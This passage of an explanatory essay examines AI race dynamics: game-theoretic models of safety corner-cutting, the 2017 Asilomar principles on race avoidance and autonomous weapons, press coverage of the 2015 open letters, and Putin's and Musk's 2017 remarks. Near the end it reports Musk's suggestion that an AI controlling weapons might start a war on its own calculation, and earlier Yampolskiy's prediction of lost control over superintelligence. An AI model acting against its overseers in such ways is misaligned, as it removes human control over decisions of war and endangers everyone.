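The information result is hard to act on. Teams can't forget what they know about themselves, and Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that would lower enmity. Inspections under an agreement would also reveal teams' capabilities, so the result matters to anyone designing such an agreement.

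### What later models changed

The 2013 results depend on the assumptions that there is only one winner, that the best team always wins, and that everyone knows exactly how much risk comes with a given level of safety. They also depend on the teams choosing once, at the same time, with no chance to respond to each other. Later researchers have relaxed most of these assumptions, and the information result has changed the most.

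Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the model. In their version, which has two states, a higher score makes a state more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. The effect of a higher score depends on a number m, which they call decisiveness. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. A state that is half a point ahead wins 62 percent of the time at m = 1 and 99 percent of the time at m = 10. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model reduces to the 2013 model.

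More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to change who wins. It is still never worse for teams to be ignorant of their own capability than to know it privately. But public information is safer than private information unless the race is very decisive. In their main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the switch comes at m = 6, when a half-point lead already wins about 95 percent of the time. They suggest that openness is best early on, when nobody knows what will work, and that secrecy is safer near the end. The atomic bomb went through both stages. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so it was unclear what extra effort would achieve. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb could be built soon.

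Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical evidence is less rigorous than their mathematics. In 1957, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Americans believed they were far behind and built quickly. In 1961 they discovered that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to their 40, and by 1965 they had more than a thousand. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about Soviet forces might have prevented this buildup. Perhaps it would have, but building many missiles is different from building unsafe ones, so the case is better evidence that fear of being behind speeds up a race than that it reduces precautions.

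Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also considered a version of the model in which the loser can cause a disaster, for example in a failed test. This made the race even more dangerous, because each state benefits less from its own caution and the loser tends to be the weaker and more careless of the two.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the prize as a military technology, such as a new biological weapon or a powerful AI system. The equations are the same for either. The model assumes that rushed development can cause a disaster for everyone, including the state that rushed. This assumption fits an engineered pathogen or a general AI, but not the armed quadcopter of the 2015 letter, which is harmful when it works as intended. A military that rushed bad quadcopters into service would mostly endanger its own troops and nearby civilians.

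The assumption that everyone knows the danger is probably too optimistic. Müller and Bostrom's respondents disagreed widely about the risk of catastrophe, and AI developers presumably do too. A team that underestimates the danger will take fewer precautions than its rivals and so be more likely to beat them, which would make the real race worse than the one in the model.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. In this model, better safety techniques don't necessarily help. If the competitors have been holding back their riskiest systems, making those systems somewhat safer may tempt them to deploy them. This is called risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster because the car has better brakes, and it can cancel or outweigh the benefit of the improvement.

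Stafford and colleagues also found that an even race is sometimes safer. When the rivals are bitter enemies and the trailing team is fairly capable, that team neglects safety to try to take the lead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. When enmity is moderate or the trailing team is weak, that team waits, and the danger comes if it catches up. In the 2013 model with public information, the risk is always highest when the teams are evenly matched, because competition then leads both to take no safety precautions.

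### When firms can slow down and speed up again

The most hopeful results come from models in which the competitors make more than one decision. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether two firms that care only about profit would ever slow AI development to let safety research catch up without a government forcing them to. They wrote shortly after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for such a slowdown.

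In the model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from a full stop to a maximum. Safety research advances at its own steady pace. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of what safety research can handle, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk grows as that gap widens. Unless a disaster happens, both firms keep earning money, and each earns more when it is ahead.

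If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold each other to a safe pace. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Under the pacing strategy, a leader gets some distance ahead of the safety research and then stops until either the research or its rival has caught up. It can stop because its rival also has profits to lose and will slow down in turn. Faster safety research and patience about profits both make pacing easier to sustain.

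Secrecy has the opposite effect to the one in the 2013 model. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. Armstrong and colleagues could not have found this because nobody in their model has time to respond to anything. Since real developers watch each other and adjust, the newer result seems the better guide to long stretches of a race, and the older one to a final sprint.

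The hopeful part depends on there being no outright winner. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firm that is behind still earns money and can always catch up later. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes instead that the winner gets a large prize and everyone else gets little. It finds that if a catastrophe would hurt all the players equally, making it worse does nothing to deter anyone from racing, because the harm enters everyone's calculation in the same way and cancels out.

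That also conflicts with the 2013 model, in which enmity measures how bad losing is relative to a disaster. A worse disaster therefore lowers enmity and leads to more caution. In the model, a careful team reduces the danger if it wins, but in a pure rush to be first, a player who expects the rival to run the same risk anyway gains no safety by holding back. Much therefore depends on whether coming first brings a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom and Christiano disagreed about.

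### Bostrom on race dynamics and the common good

Bostrom presented the model to a much wider readership in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, as part of a case for collaboration. He defined a race dynamic as a situation in which one project fears that another will overtake it. The other project need not exist. The Allies, for example, hurried to build the atomic bomb because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close to having one.

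Bostrom also considered whether a race could lead to violence. If two states were racing to superintelligence and the winner would take everything, the one behind might attack in desperation, and the leader might strike first to prevent that. But he thought most of the expected harm from competition would come from neglecting precautions rather than from fighting.

*Superintelligence 28*, a later instalment of the online discussion that Katja Grace hosted, criticised the chapter's version of the model because Bostrom describes precautions as a mere penalty on performance. If they were only that, no team would take any, with or without competitors. Teams take precautions because they want the world to be worth having if they win, so competition will often lead to too little safety rather than none. The 2013 formulas support this, since safety falls to zero only in special cases, such as when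 skill hardly matters.

Miles Brundage, whose comments the page reproduces, made the more basic objection that safety and capability may not trade off against each other. Customers may prefer companies that behave well, many researchers care about safety for its own sake, and an AI that works closely with people over a long time may need to be safe to be useful. If so, the subtraction c − s is wrong for at least part of the field, and a company could gain by being careful. Brundage valued the model mainly for exposing assumptions and prompting richer models. One reader replied that it makes sense to concentrate on cases where incentives do not encourage safety, since those are where a change of policy matters. That is a fair reason to study the race, but it does not show that a race is likely.

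Bostrom proposed that the competitors collaborate, which would reduce haste, allow more safety work and let people share ideas about control. He also argued that fairness requires everyone to get a share of the benefits, because everyone bears the risk of superintelligence, including people who never agreed to it. Sharing should also require little sacrifice. Most people would rather be certain of one galaxy's worth of resources than have a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies, so a deal that guarantees everyone a small share should appeal even to selfish people, though less to someone whose aims have no natural limit.

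Such a deal is easiest to strike early, while nobody knows who will win, but few people then think it important enough to negotiate. Bostrom therefore proposed starting with a "common good principle", that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". A reader of *Superintelligence 28* expected everyone to support this until somebody pulled ahead, after which nobody would share. In the model's terms, the principle reduces enmity only as far as the rivals believe each other. Signers give up nothing by declaring support early, so a declaration is weak evidence of what they would do with a lead.

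### Tomasik: robots as a link between the races

*International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Tomasik 2013) discusses the two races in separate sections, one on AI arms races, in which countries compete to build general AI, and one on robot arms races. A third section covers nanotechnology. Brian Tomasik wrote the essay for the Foundational Research Institute in December 2013 and revised it until February 2016.

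Tomasik expected governments to end up in charge of general AI. He thought that unless the militaries of powerful countries were very naive, they would not let companies continue developing something so important to national security, and that the US military would at some point confiscate the project from Google or Facebook. The Manhattan Project and the space race suggested to him that the government could then develop the technology itself. No such takeover has happened so far. When Fudenberg and Koh described the argument over pacing in September 2026, the people calling for restraint were still the heads of private companies.

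Tomasik cited *Racing to the Precipice* on the danger that teams racing to build AGI would skimp on safety. He added that a country at odds with its rivals is more inclined to use AI as a weapon. In arguing for collaboration, Bostrom had pointed out that competing teams would not share ideas about controlling AI. Tomasik noted that they would not share ideas about building it either, which would slow everyone down, so the net effect of the rivalry on safety is uncertain.

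The section on robots suggests how the weapons race could contribute to the AGI race. Google's search algorithms and Facebook's image recognition each do one thing, but a robot needs clear goals and the ability to act effectively in the world, which seemed to Tomasik to require something closer to a general mind. He therefore thought robotics was a plausible place for general AI to emerge first. He also thought military competition was one of the most likely reasons for a rush into robotics, and wrote that a race to build drones and autonomous weapons was already under way to some degree.

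The link between autonomous weapons and general AI is possible but weaker than it looked in 2013. An armed quadcopter has to recognise a target and fly to it, and an army that wants ten thousand of them has good reason to keep the software simple and cheap. The systems that have come closest to general AI since then are language models rather than robots, and companies trained them largely on text and sold them mostly to civilians. Military demand may still advance AI by providing money and computing power.

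### Would talking about a race start one?

A friend warned Tomasik that essays like his might do harm, because governments that took the idea of an AI arms race seriously might begin one earlier and leave less time to prepare. Tomasik quoted a remark by the philosopher David Chalmers that seemed to support this. When Chalmers discussed the risks of an intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, somebody asked whether the military might try to prevent the creation of such AI. The consensus was that it would not, because that would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. From the American government's point of view, its own superhuman AI would be risky, but a Chinese one would be far riskier. Chalmers published the remark in 2010, so the group at West Point had reached the high-enmity case by then without using a model.

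Tomasik thought it was probably safe to publish. Films had already made the idea of very powerful AI familiar, so staying silent would not stop it from spreading. Governments that thought about the problem decades ahead would have time to negotiate and less reason to panic, and they could hardly agree on limits to a technology they did not understand. If discussion did prove dangerous, people could still promote international cooperation without mentioning AI.

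*AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises two worries. People who hear that ignorance makes a race safer may become more secretive, which would make it harder for rival teams to trust each other. Public figures who describe AI as a winner-takes-all contest may also discourage cooperation. In the model, teams act on how bad they believe losing would be, so a leader who persuades a country that second place means ruin raises its enmity, even if the claim is false.

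## The two race principles adopted at Asilomar in 2017

In January 2017, people who had worked on both races met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman came, and so did Toby Walsh, Peter Asaro, Heather Roff and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, who had written or campaigned about autonomous weapons. Ariel Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), the organisers' page for the event, lists about 155 people, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute ran the meeting and used it to produce 23 principles for the development of AI. Two of them are about races:

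- **Principle 5, Race Avoidance:** Teams that develop AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards".
- **Principle 18, AI Arms Race:** "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided."

### Drafting and voting

The organisers started from published reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology, reduced it to a set of draft principles, and revised the draft after surveying the invitees. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft and sometimes produced several competing versions of a principle. The organisers then polled everybody on every version, and kept a principle only if at least 90 percent supported it.

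A threshold that high favours wording that few people object to. If all 155 people voted, 16 objectors could block a principle. The group included several Google executives and an official from a US intelligence research agency, so a call for a weapons treaty or for outside inspection of AI companies would probably have been blocked. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, recalled in Conn's *Bart Selman Interview* (2017) that over lunch people had thought most of the principles sounded good. Dan Weld of the University of Washington, however, was "a little bit torn" about signing because of the wording, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*. Walsh said in Conn's *Toby Walsh Interview* (2017) that there were perhaps too many principles, and that some applied to any science.

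People signed the principles as individuals, so no company or government had promised to follow them. Soon after the release, Gizmodo reported nearly 2,300 endorsers, including 880 AI and robotics researchers, and pointed out that developers could ignore the principles without consequences.

An earlier meeting at Asilomar had led to firmer rules. In 1975, biologists met there to discuss the dangers of combining DNA from different organisms. Blue and Hogan (2024) compare the two meetings in *Getting democracy wrong*. The biologists had agreed to suspend the research before the 1975 meeting, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned their recommendations on containing new organisms into guidelines that laboratories had to follow to receive its funding.

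Blue and Hogan also quote Paul Berg, the biochemist who helped organise the 1975 meeting. Berg warned that this kind of self-regulation depends on scientists from public institutions acting early, before corporate scientists dominate the research. Companies were already leading AI research by 2017, which is a serious problem for a principle that relies on their restraint. Blue and Hogan are less reliable about attendance. They say that over 1,000 people took part and that the AI critic Meredith Whittaker was conspicuously absent, although the organisers' page places her in the group photograph.

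### What each principle leaves out

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three parts. Principle 5 is the last under "Research Issues", and Principle 18 is the last under "Ethics and Values". Neither is in the third part, "Longer-term Issues", which covers superintelligence and self-improving AI. Principle 5 therefore applies equally to a start-up selling software to radiologists and a laboratory trying to build general AI. Principle 23, the last in the list, is more closely related to the AGI race. It repeats Bostrom's common good principle almost word for word and adds that superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

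Principle 5 at least specifies who should act, "teams developing AI systems", but it gives them little guidance. Teams could "actively cooperate" by publishing their safety research, inspecting each other's work or merging, and a company might accept the first but refuse the others. The field also had not agreed on any safety standards, as Gizmodo noted, so nobody could have shown that a team had cut corners.

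The heading, "Race Avoidance", is also broader than the sentence under it, which would allow teams to race as hard as they liked if they were careful. The principle does not change the number of rivals or the enmity between them, which push teams to cut corners in the 2013 model.

Principle 18 does not specify who should avoid an arms race or how. It could apply to governments, arms manufacturers or the researchers who signed it. The 2015 letter had called for a ban, but a person who opposed a ban could sign Principle 18 in good conscience, since almost everyone is against arms races. Read strictly, it rules out only a race, so it would allow every army in the world to acquire autonomous weapons gradually.

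In Conn's *Anca Dragan Interview* (2017), the roboticist Anca Dragan agreed fully with Principle 18 and assumed that avoiding a race would take international treaties. But she also worried about turning principles into policies, because nobody writing a law, or a goal for a robot, can imagine every situation in which it will apply.

Some people tried to supply the details that Principle 5 left out. In May 2017 a small group met in Prague at the offices of GoodAI, a company working on general AI, to prepare a public competition for ideas on "AI race avoidance" (GoodAI, 2017). They spent the day defining the scope of the problem, sketching scenarios and identifying the relevant actors.

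### March 2017: the commentary on weapons

After the conference, Conn wrote a series of articles on the principles for the institute, drawing on interviews with people who had signed them. *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017) appeared on 9 March and dealt with Principle 18. In a footnote, Conn explained that the principle concerned lethal autonomous weapons and that a later article on Race Avoidance would look at companies racing to create AI.

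The footnote clearly separates the two races, but if Principle 18 is about weapons and Principle 5 is about companies, neither covers a government racing to build general AI.

The article is worded less carefully than its footnote. Conn began with the nuclear arsenals of the Cold War, then in the next sentence combined "the race to create increasingly powerful artificial intelligence" with governments' tests of AI in weapons, and concluded that an "AI arms race" might already be under way. All the evidence that followed was military, such as the Pentagon's request for $12 billion to $15 billion for AI and autonomous weapons in its 2017 budget.

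The researchers quoted in the article agreed that an arms race would be bad, but they worried about different dangers. Walsh thought militaries were already racing and would begin by fielding "stupid AI". He thought these machines would be unable to tell soldiers from civilians, that despots and terrorists would use them, and that hackers could repurpose them. These dangers don't depend on machines becoming smarter, and smarter machines would reduce some of the harm.

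In Conn's *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (2017), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answered in one sentence that weaponised AI was a weapon of mass destruction and that an AI arms race was "likely to lead to an existential catastrophe for humanity". He did not explain how. Cheap drones might kill enormous numbers of people, but it is hard to see how they would kill everyone. Elsewhere in the interview he predicted that people would lose all control over superintelligent systems, so his answer to a question about weapons may have reflected a fear about general AI, namely that military competition would produce such systems.

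Conn wrote that there seemed to be a general consensus against a race, but a reader could easily miss how far apart Walsh and Yampolskiy were. An army might respond to Walsh's complaint by investing in software that recognises civilians better. Yampolskiy, on the reading that fits his other answers, feared more capable military AI itself.

Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer, raised a different concern. In the Future of Life Institute's *Kay Firth-Butterfield Interview*, she said it was terrifying to imagine police forces using such weapons at home. That could happen even in a country with no military rival.

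### Whose fault is a race?

Weld fervently hoped that there would be no arms race in autonomous weapons, but objected that Principle 18 had no "operational form". Since a race takes two sides, Weld asked whose fault it would be if one broke out. Weld imagined each side denying that it was racing, and offering to avoid a race if the other would relax and let it make its own weapons more accurate.

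This is the best criticism of Principle 18, because racing involves several parties and a rule against it gives none of them an instruction to follow alone. A country can comply with a ban on a particular weapon, such as landmines, by destroying its own, whatever its neighbours do. The two sides in Weld's example need not be lying, since in a security dilemma each may sincerely believe that its own weapons are a precaution and that the other side's are a threat. More accurate weapons would meet Walsh's complaint about machines that cannot distinguish civilians, but they would also give the other side a reason to respond.

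Selman's remarks in the same article come closest to a reply, though Conn interviewed the two separately. Selman accepted that whether countries *can* avoid an arms race may be a much harder question than whether they should. He thought the principle was valuable mainly because it could start a discussion among policymakers like the earlier ones about atomic and biological weapons. Countries might look at the risks, decide together that the development was bad, and agree to limit it.

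That defence is modest but still slightly overstated. Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and the 2015 letter had already brought the researchers into the debate. Discussion can also continue for years without leading to negotiations. Conn wrote in March 2017 that the UN's new formal talks would probably lead to negotiations on a ban or restrictions. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials were still calling on states to begin negotiating, as the Future of Life Institute reported.

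The philosopher Patrick Lin had a stronger argument for principles without penalties. He told Gizmodo that the United States had never joined the treaty against anti-personnel mines but kept to it anyway, because breaking such a strong norm would have serious consequences. But his example supports Weld as much as the principles, because the norm on mines works because everyone knows what a mine is and can tell when an army lays one. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), Lin himself expected "a rough ride" if norms were the main line of defence.

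### August 2017: the commentary on companies

*Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), the article promised in the footnote, came out on 4 August. Conn described firms competing for money, prestige and market power, and quoted Elon Musk on why they have to keep racing. The possible harms range from biased software to an accidental catastrophe. Most of the article is about ordinary competition over products, with general AI as the extreme case.

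Lin nevertheless called it an "arms race". He said that competition was good but an arms race was bad, so AI researchers first needed a culture of cooperation. He seems to have used the term loosely, since his argument has nothing to do with weapons. He worried that there was no AI community to have such a culture. Lawyers and architects have licences, required training and codes of ethics, but anyone who can write code may work on AI, even without a school certificate. Without a defined membership, the field will struggle to discipline people who cut corners.

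The article's quotation from the philosopher Susan Schneider is even more confusing. She says that the problem will be "countries or corporations that have a stake in secrecy" and, after an ellipsis, warns that superintelligent AI could endanger humanity if it results from "this race". The ellipsis omits a sentence, found in Conn's *Susan Schneider Interview* (2017), in which Schneider returned to the subject of warfare and worried "that we are entering an AI arms race". She meant that military competition might produce superintelligence, but without that sentence a reader would naturally take "this race" to be the one between companies. Conn noticed that the conversation had drifted and asked whether Schneider also worried about companies hurrying to be first with a product. Schneider said that she did, and suggested regulating AI products the way the US regulates medicines.

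Susan Craw, a professor of AI in Aberdeen, discussed both principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Susan Craw Interview*. On Principle 5, she thought that cooperation would be hard for teams racing to bring out a product, and that the only way to police it was to get people to accept the principle. On Principle 23, however, she imagined a rogue state developing superintelligence, and then a "superintelligence arms race" like the nuclear one. She hoped that the well-behaved countries would keep up because there were more of them and they could share their work. The March footnote had left out this kind of race, between states to build general AI.

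At the end, Conn added another race, which is part of the competition for national leadership in AI. She wrote that the Partnership on AI, a group where companies discussed good practice, had mostly Western members, while companies in China and elsewhere were trying to catch up with American and European ones and perhaps "beat" them.

### Why a team might cut corners

The psychologist Joshua Greene thought cutting corners on safety was selfish, because a team would do it only if it expected to get most of the benefits of winning for itself, and it would put everyone else at risk to get them. Greene hoped the principles would help by setting expectations early. He told the Future of Life Institute that most people were still comfortable saying that humanity's most powerful creation should serve the common good, but might feel differently once they held that power.

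Greene's diagnosis fits a company chasing profits, but it leaves out a motive that matters in the 2013 model. A team that believes its rivals are reckless or would misuse the technology may hurry because it thinks this will benefit everyone. Telling such a team to be less selfish will not slow it down, because it already thinks it is acting for others.

John Havens, of the engineers' association IEEE, doubted that developers gain much by cutting corners. He argued that a company that takes the time to ask how its system will affect people builds trust and finds ways to improve the product, so a company that skips those questions innovates less. This argument is close to Brundage's objection to the model, and it is probably right for many products. It is less convincing for a developer who expects the first general AI to decide the race permanently, because better products later would not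 help the loser.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* made a much more precise request than Principle 5, with the actors, means and test that the principle lacked. The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors. Laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, outside experts would audit them, and governments would impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

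The companies did not pause. Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that this was because their executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". Even a precise request failed while each company expected its rivals to carry on, so vague wording was not the only weakness of Principle 5. The Future of Life Institute now says that competition is already forcing the leading developers to cut corners, and it asks lawmakers to intervene.

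## How press coverage, Elon Musk and Vladimir Putin joined the two warnings, 2015 to 2017

Conn's footnote separating the weapons race from the race between companies cannot have reached many people. Most of the public learned about both subjects from the news, often in the same article and usually in connection with the same famous people. Journalists had some reason to cover the two together, because in 2015 the Future of Life Institute published one open letter on AI safety and another on weapons, and many people signed both.

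### The January 2015 letter

The safety letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), came out of a conference the institute held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. It had over 70 signers by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival. The letter asks for research rather than a ban. Its central sentence is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The AGI race is dangerous because they might not, but the letter does not describe a race or mention weapons, superintelligence or extinction. It leaves particular research problems to an attached paper.

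The press made the letter sound more alarming. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* said the signers were addressing concerns about AI "developing beyond human control".

The letter's signers worried about quite different things. They included Russell and Walsh, who would announce the weapons letter in July, and Armstrong and Bostrom, who had modelled the race to build the first AI. Hawking, Musk, Wozniak, Hassabis, LeCun and Bengio signed both letters.

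Grant money also went to both causes. On 15 January, Musk announced a gift of $10 million for research in the spirit of the letter, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported on its website. The institute awarded the grants on 1 July, four weeks before the weapons letter. According to Splinter's *Very smart people are freaking out about autonomous killer robots*, the largest went to Bostrom for a research centre on the long-term dangers of AI, and another paid for work on lethal autonomous weapons. A reporter looking into the background of the July letter would therefore have found the same institute, donor and grant programme behind both subjects.

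### What the newspapers made of the July letter

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015) lists 1,821 articles from the weeks around the launch, 594 of them in English. The total is a little too high because the intern who compiled the list did not fully separate coverage of the weapons letter from coverage of Stephen Hawking's other worries about AI. The list includes articles about a question-and-answer session on AI that Hawking was holding on Reddit that week. One of these, "Stephen Hawking warns against rise of AI machines", ran in 19 Canadian newspapers.

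Many outlets printed versions of stories by two news agencies, the Associated Press (AP) and Agence France-Presse (AFP), which covered the letter very differently. AP (2015) kept to weapons. It reported the arms race, the black market and the case for robots that might save lives, and did not mention films or earlier warnings about AI. AFP mentioned the Terminator in the text of *No sci-fi joke* (2015) and in a picture caption, where it credited the films with spreading the fear that such machines "could lead to the end of humans".

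The Terminator was a natural but misleading choice of picture. In the films, a military computer network called Skynet turns on humanity, so the danger comes from both weapons and uncontrollable AI. The quadcopter in the letter, by contrast, is dangerous because it follows the orders of whoever owns it.

Four other reports show how much the treatment varied: the BBC's *Killer robots*; a Live Science article that the Christian Science Monitor reprinted as *Musk, Hawking*; a New York Times story that ran in The Irish Times; and Splinter's article, first published by Fusion.

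| Report | Headline | Films | Wider fears about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFP | "No sci-fi joke: 'killer robots' strike fear into tech leaders" | The Terminator, in text and picture | A photo of Hawking, captioned with his view that AI threatens mankind |
| BBC | "Killer robots: Tech experts warn against AI arms race" | None | A photo of Hawking, his warning that AI could end mankind, and a question about machines nobody can turn off |
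| The Christian Science Monitor | "Musk, Hawking: Terminate killer robots before they terminate us" | The Matrix and 2001: A Space Odyssey | Hawking's warning and the January letter |
| The Irish Times | In the New York Times: "Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Among Hundreds to Urge Ban on Military Robots" | None | One paragraph on Musk and Hawking |
| Splinter | "Very smart people are freaking out about autonomous killer robots" | One, unnamed | Opens with them, then treats weapons as a separate and nearer threat |

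All of these reports stated the letter's demand correctly, and a careful reader would not have thought that the signers wanted to ban superintelligence. The confusion came from the surrounding material, especially the headlines. Live Science's original headline was "Ban Killer Robots Before They Take Over", which describes a danger that the letter never raises. The article also claimed that the signers thought the risks could be far greater than those of nuclear weapons. The letter compared autonomous weapons with nuclear ones as a revolution in warfare and said they would be easier to make, but it did not say that they posed greater risks.

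R&D World, a trade magazine, put even the plain AP story on a page whose address begins "say no to Skynet". National Public Radio, in a story that GBH (2015) carried, interviewed Russell about Korean sentry guns and kept almost entirely to weapons. But it described the January letter as a "similar" one that had already raised the same concerns, and as evidence it quoted a passage from that letter about ending disease and poverty.

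Some journalists clearly distinguished an arms race among nations from a war against machines. Digital Trends' *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak call for autonomous weapon ban* mentions The Matrix only to say that the arms race may come before any such war. Splinter's article makes much the same distinction. These two reports suggest that a writer could use the films to attract readers and still keep the subjects separate with about one sentence of explanation.

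Experts, like reporters, sometimes ran the two warnings together. On the day of the launch, Walsh noted in The Conversation that Musk, Hawking and Wozniak had all recently warned of the dangers AI posed to mankind, then went straight on to the proposed ban. Ricardo Rodriguez, an AI researcher in Buenos Aires, told AFP that Hawking believed in a coming robot apocalypse in which AI would compete with human intelligence. "But the fact is that we are far from making killer military robots," he added, answering a claim about superintelligence with one about weapons. Later that year, a Scientific American article based on an interview with Tegmark described a super-intelligent car that follows its orders too literally, then turned to "bigger dangers" and introduced the weapons letter.

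The campaign's list records what editors printed, but none of this evidence shows how many readers were confused. A reader may well see a picture of Arnold Schwarzenegger without forming any view about superintelligence. Measuring the confusion would require asking people what they thought the letter was about.

### Putin's lesson, 1 September 2017

Two years later, the confusion appeared in the statements themselves as well as in headlines. On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, Vladimir Putin held a televised "open lesson" at a careers forum in Yaroslavl. More than a million schoolchildren were expected to watch online. According to the Presidential Library's *President of Russia* (2017), representatives of the space agency Roskosmos, the nuclear company Rosatom and other large employers attended to help talented pupils choose a profession.

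The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) reproduces Putin's opening remarks to pupils. He told them that some countries had far more people than Russia and others had better technology. He said Russia needed new advances to keep its sovereignty, and stressed that he was "referring to competitors", not enemies.

Later in the lesson, Putin called AI the future of all humankind and said it brought huge opportunities and threats that were hard to predict. He then said the famous sentence, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) quotes these remarks from a translation by the state-funded broadcaster RT.

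Three of his other points received less attention:

- It would be "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position", in the translation that AIwire's *Putin* (2017) took from the Associated Press.
- If Russia led, it would share its technology with the world, as it did with nuclear technology, according to a CNN report carried by GantNews.
- In future wars, a side whose drones had been destroyed by the other side's drones would have to surrender.

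Putin's offer to share AI technology as Russia shares nuclear technology is less generous than it sounds, because Russia exports nuclear reactors but not nuclear bombs. Even so, the offer fits poorly with a plan for world domination. Levine (2017), in *Russia, AI, and the future of war*, wrote that Putin's more reassuring remarks were "lost in the din". Meyer likewise complained that "more excitable outlets" had reported Putin as saying that Russia would use AI to take over the world.

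Putin almost certainly meant the race for national leadership in AI, and nothing he said required general AI. He was urging teenagers to take up careers in science, and he discussed AI alongside space, medicine and the brain. His remark about drones concerned the weapons race, but he made it as a separate point, not to explain what the leader in AI would gain.

Putin's sentence was nevertheless vague enough to fit all three races. The Associated Press (2017) paraphrased it as a claim about whoever reaches a breakthrough, and AIwire wrote of whoever is "first to build" the technology. Both versions turn the leader into the winner of a single race, which is how Bostrom described a decisive strategic advantage. Fox Business' *Russia's Putin* instead gave it a military meaning, adding that the country that mastered AI would also be the "leader in military might". Evanoff and Roberts, writing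 for the Council on Foreign Relations, put the remark about drone battles directly after the sentence.

The War Zone's *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* is the clearest example of the two warnings being confused. It states that neither Putin nor Musk was talking specifically about military uses of AI, but then discusses autonomous weapons at length, quotes Putin on drones, and ends with the prospect of such weapons wiping out mankind.

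Analysts quoted the sentence for years afterward to explain why Russia builds military robots. In *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, Nadibaidze (2022) accepts that competition with the United States and China is part of the reason, but finds others that have little to do with ruling the world. Russia has an enormous border to patrol, a shrinking supply of soldiers and much less money than its rivals. Its leaders also regard advanced technology as proof that the country is still a great power, as spaceflight and nuclear weapons once were. A government with these motives would want unmanned vehicles in the Arctic even if no other country were competing with it.

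On 21 September, three weeks after the lesson, Putin toured the Russian internet company Yandex and asked its head when AI would "eat us", Big Think reports. The answer was "I hope never".

### Musk's reply, 4 September 2017

Musk saw an article on the technology site The Verge about Putin's remark and responded on Twitter the following Monday, Labor Day in the United States. He named China, Russia and "soon all countries w strong computer science", and wrote that competition between states for "AI superiority" was, in his opinion, the "most likely cause of WW3". *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause of World War III* (Gajanan, 2017) reproduces the post.

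Musk added in a reply to a follower that one of the AIs, rather than a country's leaders, might start the war if it decided that striking first was the "most probable path to victory". The Jakarta Post (2017) also reported this as a possibility. Futurism's *AI Goes to War* (2017) reported that Musk believed an AI *would* start the war, although he had written "may" in the post shown directly below.

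The two posts describe different dangers. In the first, states compete for the lead in AI, and the rivalry ends in war, as rivalries over colonies or navies have before. This is the national leadership race, and it could lead to war even if the AI itself did nothing dangerous. In the second, a machine that controls weapons starts a war because it has calculated that this is how to win. The machine need not be a general AI or have turned against its owners. It is closer to Geist's example of faulty warning software, except that no president has to believe the false alarm. Neither post mentions developers neglecting safety to finish first, or cheap weapons reaching terrorists.

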